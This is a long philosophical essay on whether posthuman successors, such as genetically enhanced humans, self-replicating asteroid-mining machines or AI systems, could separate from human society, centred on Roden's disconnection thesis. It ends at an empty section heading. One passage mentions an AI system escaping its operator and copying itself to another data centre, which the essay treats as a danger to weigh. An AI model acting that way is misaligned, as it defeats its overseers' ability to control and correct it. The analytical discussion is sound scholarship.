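# Whether posthuman successors would separate from human society, and how to decide what to do without knowing

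## The claim that posthumans would separate from humanity

Posthumans are hypothetical beings that descend from humans, or from things humans have built, and are no longer human. A line of people could become posthuman if their genes were altered enough, and an artificial intelligence or a mind copied from a brain into a computer could also qualify. Some philosophers and futurists hold that such beings could one day separate from humanity, living, reproducing and choosing their purposes outside human society.

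In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal argued in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* that a scientific minority might remake their own bodies, move into space and leave everyone else behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described a much faster route in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, through minds that design better minds. Since then the philosopher David Roden has tried to define exactly what it means to say that posthumans are possible, in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010) and later work. Bernal gave his general scheme about an even chance, Vinge thought the change unavoidable if it was feasible, and Roden defends only the claim that posthumans are possible.

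### Neighbouring claims

Speculative posthumanism is Roden's name for his view that technical alteration over time could turn descendants of present humans into something that is not human. He does not say that this would be good. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) restates the view without the word "enhancement", because some alterations might deprive the successors of an ability that humans have. For example, beings who think together in a rich shared medium without sentences might lose the capacity to hold the kind of belief that a sentence expresses. Roden also makes separation part of the definition, so a descendant becomes posthuman when technical change lets it leave the network of people, institutions and artefacts on which humans depend.

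Transhumanism, by contrast, is an ethical view. Transhumanists want people to use technology to extend human capacities where this would probably improve most lives. A summary of Roden's later book, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), places this view well inside the humanist tradition, since transhumanists mostly want more of the reason, intelligence and autonomy that humanists already value. Someone can hold this view without expecting posthumans to separate from humanity, for instance because they think everyone will get the enhancements and go on living together. It is also possible to think separation is likely and dread it.

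Critical posthumanism is a thesis about what humans already are. Scholars such as Katherine Hayles and Donna Haraway reject the picture of the human being as a self-contained, self-governing mind, and they emphasize how much people think with their tools. A person who does a long sum on paper, for example, keeps part of the calculation on the page. The philosopher Andy Clark concludes that wiring humans to machines would continue a very old practice, and that there is no posthuman future to believe in. Roden agrees that human minds depend on their tools but rejects Clark's conclusion. He argues that if languages, tools and institutions gave human minds their present form, a large enough change in them could produce minds of another form, and no fixed human nature would prevent it. He seems right, since a blurred boundary between human and nonhuman in the past does not rule out a sharper one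 in the future.

Separation is different from extinction, although many people also hear the separation claim as a prediction that machines will kill everyone. A successor society could leave every human alive, and a weapon or an engineered disease could kill everyone without leaving a successor. Vinge lists physical extinction as one possibility in a posthuman era, and suspects it may not be the scariest. Whether successors would spare humans is a further question that needs its own arguments.

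### Bernal's argument from altered bodies

Bernal started with surgery, in a chapter that he asked readers to take as a fable. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive and connect its nerves to apparatus. If the first patients found this existence tolerable, people might routinely have the operation after an ordinary life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years. Each would become a brain in a short rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion, senses for radio waves or X-rays, and interchangeable limbs. A nerve that can drive an electrical device can also drive a cell in somebody else's brain, so Bernal expected permanent links between minds, and then compound minds that would outlive their members.

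Such a being would need far less oxygen and food than an ordinary human, so it would do better in space than on Earth, and it would have more room there to use its long-range senses. Bernal therefore saw the colonization of space and the mechanization of the body as complementary. He warned that people would be unable to predict the effects on the mind when they changed the body, and would probably go ahead without considering them.

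Bernal first argued by analogy with biology that only some of humanity would go, since more fish stayed in the sea than ever came out of it. But he saw that the analogy was weak, because humanity in his day had become virtually one society, and there was no precedent for a new type arising within one. He thought a society could instead give rise to another society, which would start as part of the old one and become more and more distinct.

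History seemed to count against even that. Ruling classes had repeatedly opened what looked like a permanent gulf between themselves and the rest, and each time they fell or the rest caught up. Bernal's explanation was that the aristocrats differed only superficially from the many and were not advancing in a way that would widen the gap. Neither would be true of a scientific elite that altered its own bodies and kept extending its powers.

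1. Once bodily alteration begins, there is an "effective bar" between altered and unaltered people.
2. Those who cross it are technicians, experts and people who think like them, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population.
3. The others let them go. They have peace, plenty and freedom, and nobody is forcing the change on them, so they have less cause for hostility.
4. By the time the majority grasps that something important and terrifying has happened, it is too late to act.

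Bernal then described what was holding back the split in 1929. Science needed the rest of humanity for routine labour and for talent. Nobody could tell which infants would become geniuses, so laboratories had to recruit from ever wider circles. The scientists were also loyal. They resembled their neighbours in everything except their work, and the suggestion that they were raising a new species would have shocked them.

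He thought that both brakes would weaken with time, and that the balance could then turn "almost imperceptibly". Reliable ways of spotting or producing talent would remove the need for wide recruitment. Scientific corporations with their own large funds might become almost independent states and run experiments that outsiders were less and less able to judge. Scientists might come to identify with the progress of science instead of with a class, a nation or humanity, while an education built on scientific values would make everyone else less likely to resist.

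Bernal described two possible outcomes. If altered and unaltered humans had to share one world, the better organized group would reduce the other's numbers until it was no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered humans had already moved into space, the unaltered could keep the Earth, perhaps as a "human zoo" run so cleverly that its inhabitants never noticed they were being watched.

Bernal's even chance applies to the whole scheme "or something like it", including the space colonies and the mechanized bodies, and he did not derive it from anything one could check. He also set aside, as "not impossible", a future in which humanity simply stabilizes for millennia. Parts of his reasoning are dated. Writing in 1929, he doubted that a capitalist state would ever let a scientific corporation grow rich and powerful enough, so he imagined instead a proletarian dictatorship in which scientists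 gradually become the government. He also argued that the two brakes would weaken but not how fast, so they could weaken for centuries and still hold.

The structure of Bernal's scenario has aged better than its details. Without the brain cylinders and the Soviet state, it still describes a group that changes in ways others cannot easily copy, depends on them less each decade, and does its work where they cannot follow it. A government could do most about the last of these, since Bernal's majority notices too late partly because it has stopped looking.

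### Vinge's argument from self-improving intelligence

Vinge's argument did not depend on a change of loyalty or a slow drift of institutions. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the subject to January 1983, but later writers discuss the version he gave ten years later in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA. There he named four ways technology might produce intelligence greater than human: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could together become superhumanly intelligent, the link between people and computers could grow so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain.

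Any one of these would be enough, because designing intelligent things is itself a task for intelligence. Minds better than ours could therefore build still better minds in less time, and those minds could do the same. Vinge took this step from the statistician I. J. Good, who had written of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In support of it, Vinge argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be to us roughly what we are to other animals, and the course of events would no longer depend on human decisions. Vinge called the turning point the Singularity and what follows it the Post-Human era.

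Roden, borrowing a term from the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that an intelligence explosion requires an "extendible" method of producing intelligence, meaning that improving the method yields a corresponding improvement in the intelligence it produces. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. A technology could also be extendible for a few rounds and then stall if each gain were harder to achieve than the last, which would leave minds somewhat above the human level without an explosion.

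Vinge took the possibility of failure seriously. He allowed that the philosophers who deny that machines can think might be right, or that single neurons might compute so much that the hardware of 1992 fell short of a brain by as many as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). In that case, he wrote, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work, and the world would get a golden age that was also an end of progress. But he dismissed the idea that governments might choose to stop. He thought each advance brought such a great military and economic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended in 2026.

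The claim that a ban is futile is the weakest part of the essay. It relies on competition, but competitors sometimes restrain one another. It also applies only to technologies that quickly give an advantage to whoever has them, and many routes to posthumans would not do that.

Vinge's idea of separation also differs from Bernal's. Bernal's posthumans are separated from humans by their bodies and where they live, and the separation could take generations. Vinge imagined the new era arriving within months or even days of the first superhuman mind, with posthumans separated from humans by how they think. That difference remains even in his most hopeful version, in which humans become their own successors and treat unaltered humans kindly. He thought our moral ideas depend on isolated, lasting selves, which minds that copy, merge and resize themselves would no longer have. He concluded that the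 new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

### The posthuman impasse

Vinge's remark creates a problem for anyone deciding what to do now, which Roden called the posthuman impasse. He first put it to transhumanists, who favour interventions that might one day produce posthumans and so ought to ask whether the results would be good. But the ethical ideas available to them presuppose beings that can feel pain, fear or enjoyment and, for liberals, beings that can direct their own lives. A successor with no lasting sense of itself might not have a life that could go better or worse for it, so transhumanists seem obliged to make a judgement that they cannot make.

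By 2013 Roden had widened the problem to everyone whose technical work might help create posthumans. He describes two policies. Accounting for posthumans means assessing the ethics of helping to bring them about, while discounting them means considering only what a technology does for humans and their mildly enhanced relatives. Accounting looks like a duty, because our actions come first in the causal chain and the stakes are very high, but it may be impossible in the cases that matter most. Discounting is always possible but looks irresponsible. Roden illustrates the difficulty with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which automated trading agents displace conscious beings and grind up inhabited planets for more productive uses. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful, but people facing real posthumans could not. Roden adds that they could not even assume that a world of posthumans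 without humans would be worse than one of humans without posthumans.

The impasse is real, but looser than it first sounds. Roden claims only that we "may be" unable to judge posthumans, and he goes on to argue that nothing shows them to be beyond human understanding in principle. The duty to judge them is only as strong as the chance that a given technology leads to posthumans, and he says little about that chance. His main reason for thinking posthumans possible is that evolution has produced new forms of life before, including humans, and that our own period is nothing special. This makes it hard to rule posthumans out for ever, but it gives no odds for any particular project. He proposes that we take part in making posthumans, or in becoming them, to get into a position to judge. That is not much help to an official who has to decide whether anyone should take part.

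The impasse involves two kinds of ignorance. We do not know what posthumans would be like, and we might not know what to think of them even if somebody told us.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists have long distinguished ignorance that can be measured from ignorance that cannot. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) called the first "risk" and the second "uncertainty". An insurer that covers a hundred thousand houses faces risk. It cannot predict which of them will burn this year, but it can estimate from past fires roughly how many will. Knight pointed out that over a large number of ventures, such losses become a fixed cost that one can plan for like any other.

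A firm faces uncertainty when it hires workers at agreed wages to make a product nobody has ever sold. It can list the possible outcomes, and it knows that a profit is better than a loss, but it has no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds.

Deep uncertainty goes further. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how probable the various developments are, or how to value the outcomes. Suppose a country is planning its coastal defences for the next two centuries. Its scientists dispute how fast the ice sheets will respond to warming, there are no agreed odds for future emissions, and the inhabitants differ over whether saving farmland matters more than saving marshes. More data may narrow the dispute about ice sheets but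 will do little to settle the one about farmland and marshes.

The posthuman question is deeply uncertain in all three respects: mechanism, probability and values. Bernal and Vinge describe different mechanisms. Their confidence ranges from an even chance to near certainty, Roden gives no probability, and there are no recorded separations to check any of them against. The impasse adds the doubt about values. Bernal's even chance is expressed like a risk, but it would need a run of past cases to count as one. If a planner multiplied it by an estimate of the damage, the result would still rest on a guess.

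### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make the decision more concrete. In the first, the enhancement programme, a government offers heritable changes to embryos that raise cognitive ability. Because of the cost, it pays for two births in every hundred (an illustrative figure). The children grow up in ordinary families and schools, and will pass the changes on to their own children. The ministry in charge must decide whether to begin the programme, and a few years later whether to expand it, before any of the children are old enough to show what such people do with their lives. Bernal would have expected little of the programme, because he thought that altering the germ line was slow and that flesh and blood would limit what it could achieve. But unlike the scientists of his day, the enhanced children would form a hereditary group.

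The second case is the machine settlement. A consortium wants to start an industry among the asteroids, where no human lives, using machines that mine, repair themselves and build copies of themselves from local material. Signals from Earth take many minutes to arrive and there are few operators, so the machines choose their own projects. At first, a tenth of each new machine's weight (again an illustrative figure), mainly its processors, must come from Earth, and the consortium expects that share to fall. The licensing authority has to decide before the launch, while it can still keep every machine on the ground. Later it could stop the shipments of processors, but this would have an effect only while the machines still need them.

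## Deciding what would count as disconnection

At launch the consortium's machines need processors from Earth, and the enhanced children need everything that other children need. To tell whether either group had left human society, an official would need to know what human society includes and what counts as leaving it. Roden gives three definitions that build on one another: the Wide Human, wide descent and disconnection.

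### The Wide Human

The Wide Human is a planet-wide system in which people, languages, laws, cities, machines and domestic animals sustain one another. A city or a financial market would stop if nobody operated and maintained it, and Roden compares its need for people with an animal's need for its vital organs. Much of what people can do depends in turn on the rest of the system, including the numerals and routines they use to do sums on paper.

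People have probably used techniques long enough for them to change human bodies. Once people kept dairy herds, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genes for digesting it spread. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks something similar happened with language, when early symbols created a social world that favoured brains good at learning them. Roden concludes that human beings and their techniques developed together, and that any posthumans would come from the combined system.

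For Roden, something belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on that system to keep functioning and contributes to it to some degree. He calls anything that belongs "widely human" and reserves "narrowly human" for members of the species *Homo sapiens*. People are both, while a toothbrush, a mobile phone and a pet pig are only widely human. These terms let him ask what a being needs, which an inspector can often find out, instead of what it is like.

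### Wide descent

Since some posthumans might be built, Roden cannot define descent by birth. Something is a wide descendant of humanity, he proposes, if it results from a technically mediated process and the cause of that process is either:

1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or mixed, or
2. something that is already a wide descendant.

The definition is recursive, so it can be applied to its own results. Suppose engineers build a mining machine, that machine builds another, and so on for a thousand generations. The engineers are part of the Wide Human, so their machine is a wide descendant under clause 1. Every later machine is a wide descendant under clause 2, even if no human has ever touched it. Under clause 1 alone, the later machines could fail to count as human descendants, although they exist only because somebody launched the first one.

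Almost anything people make passes this test, including toothbrushes. An earlier version, in Roden's *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, did not require technical mediation, so an ordinary baby would also pass. In both versions, wide descent concerns only where something came from, so a wide descendant may or may not be human.

### The disconnection thesis

Roden's thesis is that a wide descendant of humanity is posthuman if and only if:

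1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration, or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

He describes the descendants as having gone "feral", meaning that they can function and reproduce outside the human network. Humanity has been through revolutions, such as the change from hunting and gathering to settled life, but technical change has not yet enabled any part of the Wide Human to function outside it. The thesis leaves open how clever posthumans would be, what they would be made of and which technology would produce them.

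Clause 2 covers the offspring of disconnected beings, who could not cease to belong to the Wide Human because they would never have belonged to it. Oddly, it also means that if a later generation came back, took jobs in a human port and ran on the city's electricity, its members would still be posthuman by descent. "Posthuman" therefore describes a being's history, but for most decisions it matters more whether the being is disconnected now.

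Clause 1 is also ambiguous. Membership requires both dependence and contribution, so a thing could apparently lose it by failing at either. Read literally, the rule already excludes a computer worm that spreads through servers run by people and does nothing useful for anyone. But the worm would vanish if people switched the servers off, so it is hardly feral. The image of the feral descendant seems closer to what Roden means, and on that reading a thing is outside only if it can keep going and reproduce without the Wide Human.

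The word "disconnection" has also changed its meaning. In the earlier abstract, Roden first uses it for the possibility that posthuman lives might be impossible for humans to understand or to compare with human values. Later in the same abstract, he reworks it to mean splitting off from the Wide Human. A being could meet either condition without meeting the other. One whose thoughts nobody could follow might still depend on human electricians to keep its data centre running, while one that people understood perfectly might live on a distant moon without human help.

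### Why ruins and old phones do not qualify

In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) stipulates that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise a mobile phone in a landfill, a ruined factory or a rusting hulk would count as disconnected, because each came from the Wide Human and no longer does anything for it.

Daryl Wennemann, following Kant, holds that a true agent is a person, someone who can answer for their reasons and belong to a moral community. If so, every posthuman agent would have to be a social being rather like us, whatever its body was made of. Roden wants a definition that leaves this open, so he requires only that an agent be a system that maintains itself. How well it does so depends on its functional autonomy, which is its capacity to exploit the world in order to survive while becoming useful to other things. A person loses some functional autonomy by developing arthritis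 and gains some by learning a skill.

Nemura (2023), in *ポストヒューマン状況に立ち現れた＜倫理＞*, a Japanese study of Roden's ethics, reconstructs the reasoning in five steps, which a plant can illustrate. At any moment the plant has functions, which are interdependent processes it needs in order to exist, such as photosynthesis and the uptake of water. Whatever a function requires, such as light, has value for that function. The plant takes up that value by carrying out the function. It can also gain functions by producing something of value to other self-maintaining systems, as a flower does for bees. A system that does both is functionally autonomous, and none of the five steps requires it to have a mind.

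Because the processes must depend on one another, the sun does not count as part of how a plant functions. Photosynthesis needs sunlight, but the sun's nuclear reactions do not depend on the plant. A virus is harder to classify, because outside a cell it is an inert piece of RNA or DNA with no metabolism of its own.

So a successor can disconnect without being self-sufficient, since no living thing is self-sufficient. If the consortium's machines run on sunlight, they depend on the sun as plants do, but nobody can withhold sunlight. Their dependence on processors is different because people make the processors and can stop. An AI model is more like the virus, because it is an inert file until it runs on a computer, which people supply.

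A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Roden says too little about the difference between agents and moral agents. The complaint is fair, and it matters in practice because a group of successors with a high degree of functional autonomy could look after itself, yet people might still be unable to reason with its members, hold them responsible or trust them to keep an agreement.

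### Essences, species and capacities

A simpler approach would be to identify the human essence, a property that no human can lack, and call any descendant without it posthuman. This would also ease the posthuman impasse. If humans were necessarily persons who deliberate and direct their own lives, one way to become posthuman would be to lose those abilities, and we could say beforehand that something of value would be lost. Roden compares this method with negative theology, which describes God only by saying what God is not.

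He objects that essences seem to play no part in our best explanations of how living things, technologies and societies came about. Natural selection, for example, amplifies some of the differences between particular animals, and no fixed form of the species shapes those animals. Roden follows the philosopher Manuel DeLanda in treating a species as a very large individual, spread over space and time, and he thinks of the Wide Human in the same way. A posthuman would then be a part that has separated from that whole.

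This shows that science can explain where humans came from without an essence, but not that humans have nothing important in common. Roden accepts that thinking in sentences might distinguish humans from everything else and might keep other kinds of thinker out of human society. In 2018 he gave a plainer reason for not relying on essences, which is that nobody knows what the human essence is, if there is one. Some critics reply that without an essence there could be no posthumans either, because there would be no "us" for them to differ from. The Notre Dame reviewer sides with Roden here, because the critics wrongly assume that two groups can differ significantly only if they differ in essence.

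According to Roden, the bioethicist Nicholas Agar also avoids essences but defines posthumans biologically. He starts from Ernst Mayr's biological species concept, which separates sexually reproducing species by whether their members breed with one another. On this view, posthumans would arise if and only if radical enhancement created a reproductive barrier between the enhanced and everyone else.

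Roden has three objections to applying this concept to engineered beings. First, laboratories can already move genes between species, so natural breeding barriers might matter much less if this became routine. Second, the concept doesn't apply to anything that does not reproduce sexually, which rules out artificial intelligences and uploaded minds. Third, it treats natural sources of order as more important than artificial ones, which might not remain true. These objections are decisive for machines but weaker for heritable enhancement, because enhanced people would still mostly have children in the usual way, at least for a while, and a ministry could find out whether they were able to have them with unenhanced people.

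In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) proposes defining a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human can reach without new technology. The three capacities he lists are healthspan (staying healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. Somebody who was still vigorous at 150 would therefore qualify on healthspan alone.

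The three tests often disagree. Bostrom imagines a person who celebrates a 170th birthday, has invented new forms of art, talks with friends in a language that grew out of English and does voluntary work to reduce the suffering of wild animals. This person is posthuman by Bostrom's test, but Roden's test would count them as a healthy member of the Wide Human, and would still do so if everybody else had the same abilities. If some enhanced people could not have children with unenhanced people but still lived next door to them, Agar would call them posthuman and Roden would not. Roden would count machines no cleverer than beetles as posthuman if they could mine, repair themselves and copy themselves without human help, and had enough functional autonomy. These machines would fail Bostrom's test on cognition and emotion, and could pass it on "healthspan" only under a strained reading of that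 word.

Bostrom's definition suits his question of whether a posthuman life could be good for the person living it. He deliberately set aside risks and social consequences. An authority that wants to know whether it could still influence a group of successors needs something closer to Roden's test, because influence depends a good deal on who needs whom.

### The test on six cases

It is easier to judge whether something could live outside the Wide Human if we consider its energy, repair, copying and purposes separately. A system needs the first three to continue and multiply. We include purposes because Roden's 2018 account treats the ability to acquire purposes not set by humans as a plausible condition of becoming posthuman.

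| Case | Energy | Repair | Copying | Purposes | Outside the Wide Human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | A human hand | None | Human factories | Its user's | No |
| Feral pig | Finds its own food | Heals | Breeds | Its own | Yes, but not through technical alteration |
| Isolated human colony | Its own | Its own | Its own | Its own | No, on the most natural reading |
| AI system | Power stations run by people | Human technicians | Copies its files, but needs chips from factories run by people | Partly its own, at most | No |
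| Enhanced children | As for other people | As for other people | As for other people | Their own, formed in human society | No |
| Machine settlement at launch | Sunlight | Its own, except for processors | Nine tenths local by weight, the rest from Earth | Its own | Not yet |

A domestic pig shows why the thesis mentions technical alteration. The pig is widely human, and if it escapes and lives wild, it has left the Wide Human. But nobody gave it the ability to do so, since pigs could live in forests before people kept them, and breeding has if anything made them more dependent. Now suppose a laboratory altered some pigs to survive Arctic winters, and they escaped and multiplied where no pig could live before. These pigs seem to meet Roden's definition, which is an awkward result. He might answer that he is interested in "powerful nonhuman agents", and that the pigs' functional autonomy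 is too modest to matter. That would be reasonable, but the thesis would then need a threshold of power, which it doesn't provide.

Isolation alone is not disconnection. A few thousand people on a remote island, or on Mars, could lose contact with everyone else and manage well. They are better understood as having brought a piece of the Wide Human with them, since they would still depend on languages, tools and institutions, and their tools would still depend on them. Two parts of a species on opposite sides of an ocean are likewise still one species. The colonists would have left the Wide Human if leaving just meant getting by without the rest of it. One could even argue that technical alteration took the Martian colonists out, since they could manage only because of their technology, but it would be absurd to call them posthuman for that reason alone.

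The AI system fails on energy, repair and copying. Roden noted in his 2013 paper that the AI of the time needed people to build and maintain it and human artefacts to power it. AI systems have become far more capable since then, but that does not remove those needs. A system might escape the company that runs it and copy itself to another data centre, which is the kind of ability measured in tests of AI self-replication. It would still rely on people for electricity and chips. This could be extremely dangerous, but the system would still be part of the Wide Human.

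The enhanced children are also part of human society by every measure. Bostrom would count them as posthuman only if their abilities went far beyond those of today's most able people, and Agar only if they could not have children with unenhanced people.

### Partial and one-way separation

Roden expects that disconnections could happen gradually, possibly slowly compared with a human lifetime, and that some might stay partial. For instance, successors who no longer thought in sentences might keep a vestigial ability to converse with people who did. An official would therefore want a way to measure how far a separation had gone.

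To judge how separate the settlement is, it is more informative to ask how long its machines could keep multiplying without shipments from Earth than how much of each machine is made locally. The settlement makes nine tenths of each machine from local material, but no new machine works without processors from Earth, so supplying the last tenth gives Earth as much control over copying as supplying a larger share would. If shipments stopped, a two-year stock of processors (an illustrative figure) would let the machines multiply for two more years, and a chip factory of their own would let them continue for as long as they had material. A gradual decline in imports could therefore end in a sudden loss of control, and a large stockpile would weaken Earth's control before imports declined.

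Separation can also be one-sided. Suppose the settlement makes its own processors and keeps sending metal to Earth, where the mines close because asteroid metal is cheaper. The machines no longer need people, so on Roden's thesis they have disconnected, even though a cargo arrives every week. But Earth now depends on them for metal. A threat to cut off trade would have worked in the early years, but cutting it off now would mainly hurt Earth.

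An official should fill in the table twice, once for what the successors need from humans and once for what humans need from them. Extensive trade between the two groups is weak evidence of a connection in Roden's sense, because it may continue long after one group has stopped needing it.

### Is the picture naive?

Critical posthumanists object to the idea of a being that supplants "the human". Roden takes this objection from Hayles, who holds that the idea of a self-contained individual described, at best, the few people with the wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. She thinks this self-image is ending, not humanity. Herbrechter, in *Preface*, goes further and calls a simple detachment from humanism, or even from the human, impossible, because the ambiguous "post" in "posthumanism" involves reworking what came before as well as moving past it. *Eleven Takes on Critical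 Posthumanism* (2026) makes the related point that humans became what they are through entanglement with biological, technical and other "others".

The Wide Human already more or less describes this entanglement. But the entanglement need not last, because successors could owe everything to humanity and later need nothing from it, as adults can usually live without their parents. Herbrechter's argument about a prefix can guide how we read an intellectual tradition, but we can't use it to work out whether machines in the asteroid belt will always need chips from Earth. The critics are right about inheritance, though. Disconnected successors might still use human designs, languages and habits of thought, so it would be careless to say they had nothing human about them.

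*The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book *Posthuman Life*, raises an objection that matters more in practice. The reviewer starts from the same continuity between people and technology, and asks why a separated group should become stranger than something that grew up inside the Wide Human. Modern technology develops quickly and worldwide, so a disruptive change seems more likely to start there than in an enclave in space. It would also have the resources of the whole system behind it.

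This does not refute the thesis, which is about what makes a descendant posthuman, not where the strangest beings will appear. But it is a good reason to watch for more than disconnection. A government that monitored only supply lines could miss a transformation of human life in which everybody stayed connected.

### Roden's concession

Roden himself made the most serious concession. In 2018 he wrote that the disconnection thesis has no criteria for determining when a disconnection occurs.

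Deciding what would count as disconnection requires deciding what counts as an agent, because only agents can disconnect. Roden defined an agent as a system that maintains itself, but it is unclear what maintaining oneself involves in general. An animal keeps its temperature and its boundaries within certain limits, whereas a posthuman might have no fixed limits. An extreme case is a being that could change any part of its own structure at will, which Roden calls hyperplastic. Humans might be unable to recognize such a being as an agent, and if such agents are possible, our criteria for agency do not cover all agents. Defining an agent as whatever a competent interpreter would recognize as one does not solve the problem, because we would then have to define a competent interpreter.

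Roden has the same doubt about the other half of his definition, the Wide Human. It may be another "reification of 'us'", a boundary that humans draw around themselves and then mistake for a fact about the world. He concludes that we could learn what a disconnection is only by producing one. This is almost no help to somebody who has to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

The concession weakens the general theory more than it affects ordinary cases. Roden has shown that no definition of agency is sure to cover every possible agent, but that result does not rule out learning whether a machine needs a part that only people can make. Engineers can study how a machine gets energy, is repaired and is copied even if philosophers never agree on what an agent is. The table could still falsely reassure its readers, because something might be acting for itself in a way that nobody recognized as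 action.

Purposes are harder to check. The enhanced children will choose their own goals, but all children do, and nobody concludes that they have left society. A settlement that could power, repair and copy itself might still be a mine doing exactly what the consortium asked. Independence of purpose matters most when combined with the other three kinds of independence, and an inspector can judge it only from behaviour, such as whether the machines drop a project when people on Earth ask them to.

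Where the definition leaves the boundary vague, an authority can set one by convention, as the law does with the age of adulthood. For the machine settlement, it could choose the point when the first chip factory in the asteroid belt works without help from Earth. Engineers could recognize a working chip factory, even if people still disagreed about whether the real disconnection came earlier or later. Until the factory existed, the authority would know that the machines still needed something it could withhold.

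## The ways in which separation could happen

People and their descendants stay together partly because they have children with one another, talk to one another, work for one another and live close enough to get timely replies. Writers on posthumans have described how each of these ties could break, some over centuries and others over a few years. Several of these breaks would leave the successors as dependent on human power stations as before, and so not yet disconnected from human society.

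### Breeding

In *Remaking Eden* (1997), the molecular biologist Lee Silver imagined the United States in 2350. About a tenth of the population are "GenRich", from families that have bought genetic enhancements for generations. The rest are "Naturals", who mostly work in low-paid service and labouring jobs. Mixed marriages become rare because GenRich parents don't want their children to dilute an expensive genetic inheritance, and because the two classes seldom meet as equals. Silver expected that if genetic technology kept advancing at its 1990s pace, the classes would be separate species by the end of the third millennium, unable to have children together and uninterested in trying.

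The forecast makes two claims. The first, that enhanced families would stop marrying outside their class, is plausible because rich families already often marry one another. The second is that their descendants would become unable to have children with anyone else. This would not happen quickly, because very little interbreeding is enough to keep two groups genetically similar.

The geneticist Sewall Wright showed this in 1931 with an approximation that population geneticists still use:

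F_ST = 1 / (4Nm + 1)

Here N is the number of breeding members in a group, and m is the fraction of them who come from outside in each generation. Nm is the number of outsiders who breed into the group each generation, which we can treat as the number of mixed matings. F_ST is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if every gene variant is equally common in all groups, and 1 if all members of a group have the same variants and these differ between groups.

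| Mixed matings per generation (Nm) | 4Nm + 1 | F_ST |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one every ten generations) | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 41 | 0.02 |

Group size alone doesn't change how many mixed matings it takes to keep two groups genetically similar. Gene variants become more or less common by chance, which geneticists call drift, and this happens more slowly in a large group. But one outsider is also a smaller share of a large group, so the two effects cancel out. Ten mixed matings per generation would keep groups of a million similar about as well as groups of a thousand.

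The approximation assumes many groups of equal size that exchange members at a steady rate for long enough to reach a balance, so it is only a rough guide to two unequal classes. Reaching that balance can also take a very long time. In an illustrative group of 100,000 breeding members with no outside matings, drift would need about 139,000 generations to bring F_ST to one half, or roughly three and a half million years at 25 years per generation.

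F_ST also measures genetic drift between populations, not sterility. Geneticists usually find values of about 0.1 to 0.15 between human populations on different continents, whose members have children together without difficulty. Conversely, a single rearranged chromosome can make the children of mixed couples less fertile while leaving F_ST close to zero. Silver's species would therefore have to come from changes that laboratories made to embryos, which could happen much faster than drift.

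But laboratories could also help to undo this separation. Roden's point against Agar, that technicians can move genes across breeding barriers, applies equally well to Silver. A couple who could not conceive naturally could go to a clinic. This seems a good answer to infertility between the classes, but it would do little about snobbery, because a clinic can only help couples who want a child together, and Silver's classes lose interest in each other long before they become unable to interbreed.

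The social barrier is therefore the one that matters, and governments have some influence over it. They could make the enhancements free for everyone or stop offering them, although they could not remove the changes from people who had already inherited them. The other connections between the two classes would remain. Silver's Naturals work for the GenRich, and both groups rely on the same farms and power stations. Even if they became two species that could no longer interbreed, they would remain parts of the Wide Human for as long as they ran it together.

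### Minds that cannot join the conversation

Roden imagines thinkers who share their thoughts without words, through what he calls a non-symbolic workspace. They would have less and less reason to speak, and their children might never learn to speak well. Roden thinks they might lose beliefs along with speech, partly because of the philosopher Donald Davidson's view of belief. Davidson argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that people come to understand this by comparing their beliefs with other people's in a shared language. If infants and dogs have beliefs without language, as many philosophers think, the loss would be smaller.

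Roden compares the resulting barrier to the incompatible sexual organs or preferences that keep two species apart. Unaltered people and the wordless thinkers could not take part in each other's societies, and the wordless thinkers would gradually "bud off".

Roden also draws on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger to describe a stranger case. Metzinger thinks humans experience themselves as someone in a particular place at a particular moment because their sense organs and limbs belong to one body. A swarm intelligence made of many mobile processors would have no such body, so its experience might not belong to a self at all. A person who wanted a promise from the swarm might have trouble finding anyone to give it. However, people already make contracts with companies, which have no single stream of experience, and courts enforce them. An impersonal mind could likewise be hard to sympathize with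 and still keep its agreements.

Partial separation may be more likely than complete separation. Roden imagines thinkers who use both formats and can interpret between the two societies. Contact would then depend on how many interpreters there were and whether they trained replacements. A thousand of them could keep trade, medicine and diplomacy going between two populations of millions, but this could all end if one generation saw no reason to teach the skill. While some interpreters remain, others can learn from them, so the separation is reversible. Once the last interpreter is gone, people would have to work out the successors' thinking from outside.

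Roden infers too quickly that posthumans who can't converse with humans would be disconnected from human society. Beings that think without language might still need humans to maintain their electrical systems. But the end of conversation would make a later separation harder to stop, because people would lose their means of noticing problems, objecting to them and negotiating.

### Minds that run too fast

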